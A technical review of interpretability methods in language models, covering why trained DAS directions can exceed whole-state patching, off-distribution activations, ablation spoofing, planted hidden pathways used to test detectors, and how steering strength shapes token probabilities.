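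Most of the 65 exceptions fall into two groups of 27. In one group, the IOI sentences use twenty names, so a single direction has to work for more than forty pairs of answers. DAS reached only 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect with one direction, but 1.13 to 1.60 times when it could copy 16. In the other group, the base answer is always "ever", which the models already give a probability of 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering the logit of "ever" further would increase the measured effect, but it would barely change the probability of the right answer, and so would barely reduce the cross-entropy loss.

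The team also tested the idea that DAS leaves out an interfering feature. CausalGym's number-agreement pairs change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". If changing the noun pushed the answer back, whole-state patching would look weak. But on pairs that changed only the number, DAS still reached 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on the output on average. These pairs can't rule out interference from some other property of the plural form.

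Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either. The effect of DAS exceeded the total effect on unseen IOI templates in all 13 models tested with two names. Held-out examples can reveal a direction that works only for particular names, but not one that overshoots for every name.

CausalGym's ranking of methods fits this account once an error in its code is corrected. The released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the error and re-ran those tasks at five model sizes. Only DAS, which is trained to produce a larger effect, clearly exceeded whole-state patching, scoring 1.9 to 3.7 times as much. The difference of means scored 0.96 to 0.98 times as much as whole-state patching.

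### Excess inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz examined earlier layers by dividing sentences into short regions and patching the last token of one region at one layer. They call each combination of region and layer a cell. In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 cells that the change of input reached. The median excess at those cells was 0.14 times the total effect.

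Much of the effect ran through attention. When an attention head gives a word little attention, a small increase in the word's score adds little more. If the word has 1% of the head's attention, raising its score by 1 increases that share only to 2.7%, but raising it by 4.6 increases the share to 50%. A head may barely respond to the difference between the two inputs, so patching the whole state leaves its attention to the word low. A trained direction can turn that same difference into a large change in the score.

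To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their values in the unpatched base run. This removed 58% of DAS's summed excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect. The rest of the excess occurs without any change in attention, and no attention layers remain at the readout.

The excess can mislead someone who uses DAS to trace where information travels. In one CausalGym task, Pythia-1b has to choose "any" after a sentence that starts with "No" and "some" after one that starts with "The". Whole-state patching has its largest effect at the first word through layer 3, then at later words, and at the main verb from layer 9 onward. At the first word in layers 6 to 8, DAS still produces 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while whole-state patching produces at most 0.06. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of that DAS effect.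 The path that Arora and colleagues inferred from their DAS map holds up, but the map also shows a strong effect at a word whose state the network has almost stopped using.

Inside the network, replacing cross-entropy with a squared error reduces the overshoot only if the target is right. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the total effect of the input as the target, the learned direction exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, almost as much as with cross-entropy (0.11). When they used the effect of whole-state patching at the same cell, the result stayed close to that value. The total effect is too large a target because a single cell normally produces only part of it.

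### Where the first-order theory fails

Gemma-2-9B has a cap on its final logits that compresses large values. The first-order calculation uses the slope at the midpoint between the two runs, where the cap is relatively flat, so it underestimates the real effects. The largest effect of a single direction exceeded the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks. Without the cap, it exceeded the prediction in none.

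The approximation is also weaker inside the network. At 4,894 cells, at least one trained DAS direction exceeded the predicted maximum. Freezing attention removed 85% of the DAS effect at these cells. The predicted excess correlated only moderately with the actual excess across cells, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The theory explains how a part can move the output more than the whole, but researchers still need to measure the effect at a particular site.

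### The dispute over dormant pathways

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the gradient is (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). The output then depends only on a coordinate that the input does not change, so patching the whole state has no effect. Patching the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described this situation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. It occurs when the patched direction is the sum of a disconnected direction, along which the model's state differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, and a dormant direction, along which the state can affect the output but does not differ between the inputs. Because the state differs along the disconnected direction, patching along the sum also moves it along the dormant one.

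Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is also $x$. For an input of 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, even though the third value, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed. Patching the whole hidden state gives 5 too, so this kind of illusion can occur without an overshoot.

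Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained directions at two sites between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The paired sentences differed only in the order of the two names, so a patch that carried the position of the repeated name should make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference.

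| Site | Whole state | Trained direction | Trained direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

On this scale, 100% means the model has no preference between the names, so a value above 100% is not in itself an overshoot. The trained direction has to be compared with the whole state. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, while copying only the trained direction weakened it considerably. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Those weights compress 3,072 numbers into 768, so training can exploit at least 2,304 dimensions that don't affect the MLP's output.

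Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals about the names' positions that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. They consider this less likely because almost exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and because they found equally misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also argue that similar directions should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

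Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They see these effects as facts about distributed representations, and would treat a well-supported example as evidence of hidden causal structure. They also argue that the test for an illusion classifies good explanations as illusions. In the toy network, for example, the third hidden value obviously carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5.

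This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. The rescaled vector is (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along it gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. The obvious direction therefore passes the test, but so does the supposedly illusory one, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector. So the toy network can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions.

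Wu and colleagues make stronger points about the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only have learned to produce one answer. That criticism seems right, but it does not apply to the IOI result, which used held-out names and sentence templates.

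Part of the disagreement is about what the patch should test. The trained MLP direction shows that a change at that site can affect the choice of name. The −8% for the whole MLP shows that, on net, the network does not normally use the site to pass on the names' positions. The whole-MLP result matters more for explaining how GPT-2 small solves the task, but it cannot rule out two signals that cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison leaves the word "illusion" open to interpretation.

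The trained direction in the residual stream also moved the output more than the whole state did, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. This excess does not discredit the direction, because evidence other than the size of its effect supports it. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it is close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78).

### The route test

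Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any reported effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer. In the joint test, count only what the site adds. Use whichever context gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
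3. If the learned direction has an effect but whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect, do not conclude that the network uses the site. If the difference between the two is also reliable, the site is "off-route".

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B for the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Each effect is given as a multiple of the total effect.

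| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Below the reference |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Excess, mostly through attention |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | Excess, none through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 | Off-route |

Across the six small models, 4,300 cells were off-route. The median learned effect in these cells was 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten was above 0.43 times. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, plus the runs that select the context, and it works for directions found by any method.

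The reference adds at most one other region, so it can miss an effect that the network produces only through three or more regions together. The experiments also covered only base models, before instruction tuning, and tested one direction at a time inside the network. They do not show how large the excess would be for steering or for edits to a model's weights.

Checking whether a learned part moves the output more than the whole requires error bars as well as a reference. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code with three random initializations and got an average of 114.7%. The interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original overshoot could be noise.

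## Internal states the model never reaches by itself

A direction trained with DAS can move the residual stream along a coordinate that the input never changes, producing an off-distribution activation, which is an internal state unlike any the model reaches on natural inputs. The later layers were trained only on states that text produces, so their response to any other state may reveal little about how the model normally works. Researchers often use this to explain strange results, but off-distribution activations are so common that pointing to one explains very little on its own.

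### Natural numbers in unnatural combinations

An intervention can create a state the model never reaches by itself, even if it only copies numbers from natural runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues) proves this for patches that copy individual coordinates. The simplest case has two coordinates. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (5, 5). The states (6, 5) and (5, 6) lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (6, 5) and the second from (5, 6) produces (6, 6), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the center.

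In general, let the source state differ from the center by $(u_1, u_2)$ and the target state by $(v_1, v_2)$. The patched state leaves a disc of radius $r$ whenever

$$u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$$

If the natural states were spread evenly over the disc, patching between a random pair would produce a state outside it about 9% of the time. Correlation between the two coordinates makes unnatural states more common. If the coordinates were always equal, every patch between two different states would produce an unnatural one.

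By the general theorem, a set that coordinate patches can never leave must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. The only convex sets that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and real activations are unlikely to fill such a box. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so changing one neuron nearly always creates a combination the model never produces. Copying the whole residual stream avoids this at the patched position, but the other positions still hold states from a different input.

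Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. They tested adding a difference of means, DAS, and replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features). They compared sets of states by earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. They caution that this does not invalidate the methods.

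In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a stronger result for steering. Prompts are countable, so they can reach only countably many points in a continuous space of activations. Under mild assumptions about the network, adding a difference-of-means vector has zero probability of landing exactly on one of those points. Even a vector built to reproduce another prompt's state at one token almost surely fails to match that prompt's state at the next token.

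The proof concerns exact equality, so a steered state a billionth of a unit from a natural one counts as unreachable. Nearly every intervention is off-distribution in this strict sense, including those with ordinary effects, so being off-distribution in this sense can't explain why only some interventions overshoot.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call the departure from natural states divergence, and they classify it by its effect on later computation. Divergence $v$ is harmless to many claims if the later computation $\psi$ ignores it:

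$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every natural state } x$$

Suppose a coordinate is 2 on some inputs and 5 on others, and later layers use only its sign. Replacing 5 with 2 may create a combination of coordinate values that no input produces, but the output stays the same because both numbers are positive.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs and affects the output only after the intervention. The paper gives a toy network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network adds their outputs and classifies the input as A if the sum is above zero. Adding the difference between the class averages to the two class B inputs makes the network classify both as A, but through different pathways.

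| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first patched input activates unit 3, which no natural input does. The second produces exactly the same unit outputs as the first A input, so it reaches the answer by a normal route even though the patched state is unnatural. Both sums match values that natural A inputs produce, so the sums alone do not show which input used a hidden pathway.

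One proposed safeguard projects the patched state onto the region between the natural A states and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Here the projection turns off unit 3, and the first patched input is no longer classified as A. But the second patch also stops working, because both patched states project to the midpoint of the two A states, where all three units output zero. So losing an effect after projection does not prove that there was a hidden pathway.

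A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the toy network, the network classifies the first patched input as A until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. Natural inputs never produce that class while the signal is below 1. A researcher who tested only weak context signals would miss the change.

Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. Activating unit 3 undermines the claim that the network normally uses the patched direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the answer.

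Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence with a penalty that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the intended values. In a synthetic task, training DAS with this penalty instead of its usual objective cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Solutions with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

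### Ablation can insert information

The values that ablations substitute for a component's output are often unnatural too, which is one reason the strength of a standard ablation is uncontrolled. Li and Janson distinguish two ways these values do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a conflict with the rest of the model.

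In their example, a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and always gives the right label. Without that component's information, the model could do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from its normal output. If the ablation instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the model gives the wrong label with certainty and the divergence is infinite. Most of that divergence comes from the false information, not from the loss of the component. The model produces the inserted value itself when it processes the other input, so spoofing does not require an off-distribution state.

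To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x; a)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the normal output and $M(x; a)$ is the output with the component set to $a$. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. Because the constant is the same for every input, it removes all the information the component carried about the input. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less expected damage, because the expected damage of a random replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. They therefore attribute any extra damage from other methods to spoofing.

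On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did a fraction of the damage of the usual methods.

| Usual method | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of the usual method's (median component) | Share attributed to spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 82.3% |

By this measure, most of the damage in a standard ablation experiment comes from the value the researcher substitutes for the component's output. The measured effect can therefore be many times larger than the component's real contribution, even if no backup or opposing component responds to the ablation.

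Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely, because every possible value of a component may convey information about the input. It can also understate a component's importance, because a constant trained to preserve the output might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely in complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

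Mueller and colleagues later included optimal ablation in MIB, starting from the component's average and adjusting it by gradient descent. Other work confirms that the replacement value can affect results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that finding IOI backup heads by single ablations scores 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation to check that the findings do not depend on using zeros.

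The choice of replacement value does not always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school math problems. Replacing the heads' outputs reduced performance on those problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages, a difference within the variation between samples. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one unusual value, but both values could still insert misleading information.

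### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested subject-verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" calls for "are", and pronoun gender, where "The king from Paris said that" calls for "he" and a sentence about a queen calls for "she".

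A planted unit reads the input $x$ of a later MLP along a direction $u$ and outputs

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^\top x - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{benchmark prompts}} u^\top x + \delta$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value that any benchmark prompt reaches, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the highest value is 3, the standard deviation is 1 and the margin $\delta$ is 0.5, so $b$ is 3.5. A patch that pushes the value to 4.5 exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation, which in most versions changes the logit difference by about 3.

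Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway, with 24 such units in each modified model:

| Pathway | What the planted units drive | Does any single unit leave its natural range? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The output directly | Yes, the planted units |
| Hijack | One existing MLP neuron | Yes |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each limited to its natural range | No, only the combination is unnatural |

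They then ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including whole-state patches, differences of means at various strengths and several versions of DAS. They compared each intervention's result when the pathways were on with its result when they were off. If it produced the source input's answer only when the pathways were on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

### Distance at the site and clamping downstream

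Liu and Chen tried to detect these cases by measuring how far the patched state lies from natural ones. They tested the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states (local PCA). They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine success, so guessing scores 0.5.

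On the gender task, both distances scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Their design favors this outcome because many of the planted pathways start just above the natural maximum and have strong effects. Naturally occurring hidden pathways might not produce scores below chance. Still, the result shows that a short distance does not guarantee a normal mechanism.

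Their own detector examines the later layers. It records the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the patched run while clamping every neuron to that range, so that a value above the range becomes its upper limit. The score is the part of the decision that disappears, relative to a typical natural logit difference:

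$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{natural}}|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution and LD for logit difference. If a patch gives a logit difference of 5, clamping reduces it to 1, and the natural median is 4, then the score is 1. Harmless divergence that never reaches the later neurons gets a score of 0.

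The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models, counting only successful interventions.

| Task and pathway | Local PCA distance | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, single units out of range | 0.21–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, unnatural combination only | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, single units out of range | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
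| Agreement, unnatural combination only | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

Clamping works well when single units leave their range, but partly because of how the test is designed. For silent pathways, clamping switches off the planted units, which is nearly the same operation that produced the labels. Liu and Chen therefore treat the in-range pathways as the informative test.

Clamping each neuron separately has the same geometric weakness as the coordinate patch, because it treats the natural states as a box. If two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never add up to more than 1 on natural inputs, clamping leaves the unnatural state (0.9, 0.9) unchanged. First projecting the later activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural ones can catch such combinations. This helped on both Pythia models, but results on the gender task remained close to chance for GPT-2 and Qwen.

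The averages also don't show how much results can vary between runs. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. In the larger models, average scores for the out-of-range pathways usually changed by only a few hundredths across random seeds.

### Training finds the shortcut

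DAS can rely on hidden pathways because its training objective rewards the right answer whether or not the model's own mechanism produces it. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the benchmark's gender task in models with out-of-range pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, this share of successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

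In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share relying on the planted pathways in the gender task from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could find the normal mechanism when the objective favored it. The penalty was less effective when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. It still reduced false successes, lowering the success rate from 66% to 17% for hijack pathways but only from 34.5% to 30% for distributed ones. At least 92% of the remaining successes relied on the planted pathways. This fits the warning, raised in the dispute over dormant pathways, that a patch can succeed where the model does not normally carry the information.

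### How often unmodified models do this

Researchers can use planted pathways to test what a detector can find, but not to measure how common hidden pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models and counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference.

| Intervention and model | Successes above the threshold |
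|---|---|
| Standard interventions, GPT-2 and Pythia | At most 0.8% for any method and task |
| Standard interventions, Qwen2.5-7B | None |
| Restricted DAS, Pythia-6.9B, three tasks | 0 of 2,232 |
| Restricted DAS, Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 49 of 154 (32%) |
| Restricted DAS, Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Restricted DAS, Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | 0 of 206 |

Here "restricted" means DAS could not use either the direction it had found without restrictions or the direction along which natural states vary most. The Qwen cases all occurred at the prompt's last token. Restricted DAS changed the agreement answer in only 6% of attempts, so the 32% is a share of rare successes in an unusual experiment.

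These cases are unconfirmed candidates for hidden pathways. The neurons involved are active on natural inputs and only exceeded their usual range. Liu and Chen measured that range on templated task sentences, so some of the flagged values might be normal on other text. Later layers can also respond to the clamping itself, so its effect does not reliably measure how much the decision depended on the clamped neurons.

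The test that produced the low rates elsewhere can also miss cases. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unnatural. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position and, in the two largest models, only every second MLP layer. So there is good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations.

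### Tools that judge by distance

Some published checks measure only the patched state. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for interpreting reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags a patched activation if its distance from natural activations, relative to their normal spread (the Mahalanobis distance), is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in reward, and pernicious otherwise.

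The threshold is far too low if the code applies the formula as written. For normally distributed activations with $d$ dimensions, a typical natural state has a Mahalanobis distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. The reward models in the paper have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical distance is about 64, and the check would flag nearly every natural state.

A better threshold would not fix the second step. Any flagged patch with a sizeable effect counts as pernicious, even if it works through the model's normal mechanism, and a patch that activates a hidden pathway while staying close to normal activations is never flagged. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

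Researchers also use distance to argue that their interventions keep activations within the natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched, steered and noised activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and treats this as within that range. But 90% of natural pairs had a similarity between 0.997 and 1.000, so 0.99 would be unusual. The paper's comparison between token positions is better evidence. The interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at every position tested, but the effect on confidence was specific to one. General disruption would not easily explain that, although a hidden pathway at that position could.

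### When the label explains an overshoot

An unnatural state explains an overshoot if the excess depends on what makes the state unnatural. To show this, a researcher has to restore natural behavior in the altered state or the later computation and observe that the excess disappears while the ordinary effect remains. Experiments by Ahmad and colleagues come close to this standard. The effect of their Qwen neuron changed sign only at doses beyond the natural range, so the unnatural dose accounts for the reversal.

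The angle to the gradient explains the excess of DAS at the readout without reference to off-distribution states. The patched states there are probably off-distribution too, but no attention or MLP layer follows, so they have no hidden pathway to activate. The cause of the 120% recovery from the two-word patch in Pythia-410m is still unknown. The patch mixes two reviews, so the combined state is unnatural by construction and may cause the overshoot, but the excess could also come from words that oppose the answer in ordinary runs. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges would test whether the unnatural state causes the overshoot by pushing them outside those ranges.

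Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tested more directly how unnatural activations affect steering. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on one billion activations. They then added noise to each steered activation and used the diffusion model to remove it, which moves the activation back toward natural states while keeping most of its meaning. At the same steering effect, the model wrote more fluently with this correction. When they steered Llama-8B-Instruct toward an "evil" persona, a strength of 3.0 with the correction gave the same fluency score as 2.0 without it.

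This is good evidence that unnatural states cause part of the loss of fluency, and that the intended effect does not depend entirely on them. But the diffusion model learned the activations of single tokens, so it cannot correct activations that are unnatural only in combination across several positions.

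## Steering too hard: effects that peak and then fall

Correcting unnatural activations preserves some fluency at high steering strengths, but it does not make the behavior grow in proportion to the strength. Doubling the strength $\alpha$ doubles the added vector $\alpha v$ but may not double the effect on the output, because token probabilities must sum to 1 and later layers normalize the residual stream before using it. A token's probability can peak as $\alpha$ increases and then fall below its unsteered level. In these cases moderate steering works as intended, unlike steering with vectors that push the wrong way at every strength.

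### Why most tokens have a peak

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze a simplified language model with no attention, MLPs or normalization. Each context $c$ has a vector $h_c$, each token $z$ has a vector $w_z$, and the token's logit is their dot product. The vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group. They assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities $p(z \mid c)$ match the training data exactly.

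The steering vector is the average of $h_c$ over a set $P$ of $q$ contexts that express the target concept, minus the average over a set $N$ of $q$ contexts that do not. Adding $\alpha v$ then raises the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, plus a constant that is the same for all tokens and therefore changes no probabilities. Here

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\left(\sum_{c \in P} \ln p(z \mid c) - \sum_{c \in N} \ln p(z \mid c)\right)$$

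This quantity, which the paper calls the log-odds, measures how much more likely the token is after contexts that express the concept. If the token's unsteered probability is $p_0(z)$, its steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left(M(z) - \bar M_\alpha\right)$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its own $M(z)$ is above this average. But steering moves probability toward tokens with high $M$, so the average keeps rising. Once it passes $M(z)$, the token starts to lose probability.

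Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, each token's probability peaks exactly once, unless the token has the highest or lowest $M$. The probability keeps rising for tokens with the highest $M$ and keeps falling for those with the lowest. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, and some peak at a negative strength, so positive steering only lowers their probability.

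### A three-token example

Suppose a model has only three tokens. After neutral text, it gives "happy" a probability of 10%, "ecstatic" 1% and "table" 89%. After joyful text, it gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The values of $M$ are the logarithms of the ratios: $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for "happy", $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ for "ecstatic" and $\ln(20/89) \approx -1.49$ for "table". Steering the model on neutral text gives:

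| Strength $\alpha$ | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "table" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 52.3% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 92.5% | Below 0.1% | Above 99.9% |

A steering strength of 1 reproduces the joyful distribution exactly, and anything stronger overshoots it. The probability of "happy" peaks at about 63% at a strength of 1.22. At a strength of 4, "happy" is less likely than without steering, even though the vector steers toward it, because probability has shifted to "ecstatic".

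As steering gets stronger, the total probability of joyful words never falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this holds for the target concept in general, and that the total follows an S-shaped curve. A researcher who measured only the probability of "happy" would see it fall and report a reversal, even though the total for joyful words levels off.

The theory also describes how steering damages the model's ordinary predictions. For small $\alpha$, the cross-entropy loss on the training data rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$ times the variance of $M$ across the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small $\alpha$ therefore roughly doubles the change in a token's probability but quadruples the added loss.

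### Very strong steering in real transformers

In the simplified model, unlimited steering gives all the probability to the tokens with the highest $M$. Real transformers behave differently because they normalize the residual stream. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ dwarfs everything else in the stream, and the normalization LN keeps little more than the direction of $v$. Later layers cannot offset this, because they read normalized inputs and their outputs stay bounded. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach

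$$\mathrm{LN}(\pm v)\,W^\top$$

where $W$ is the matrix that turns the final state into logits, and the sign is that of $\alpha$. This limit contains no trace of the prompt. The model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked, and the cross-entropy levels off instead of rising forever.

They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to Qwen 3 8B, with twelve concepts such as joy, evil and lying. For each plot they picked the eight most likely tokens at a steering strength of 200. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose to one peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near zero strength and flat at large strengths, as predicted.

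The agreement is more in the shape of the curves than in the details. When the team steered a middle layer, the tokens that came to dominate generally did not have extreme values of $M$. Steering early layers produced peaks in tokens less related to the concept. The S-shaped curve for whole concepts appeared only "more often" than not.

One exception to this pattern was mainly a measurement error. As the team steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the concept's frequency rose, dipped and rose again, which looked like a partial reversal. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the language model acting as judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that rise.

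### Inputs that already show the behavior

In the three-token example, steering makes "happy" less likely if the text is already joyful. Adding the same vector at a strength of 1 moves the model from the second row of the table to the third, and the probability of "happy" falls from 60% to 47%.

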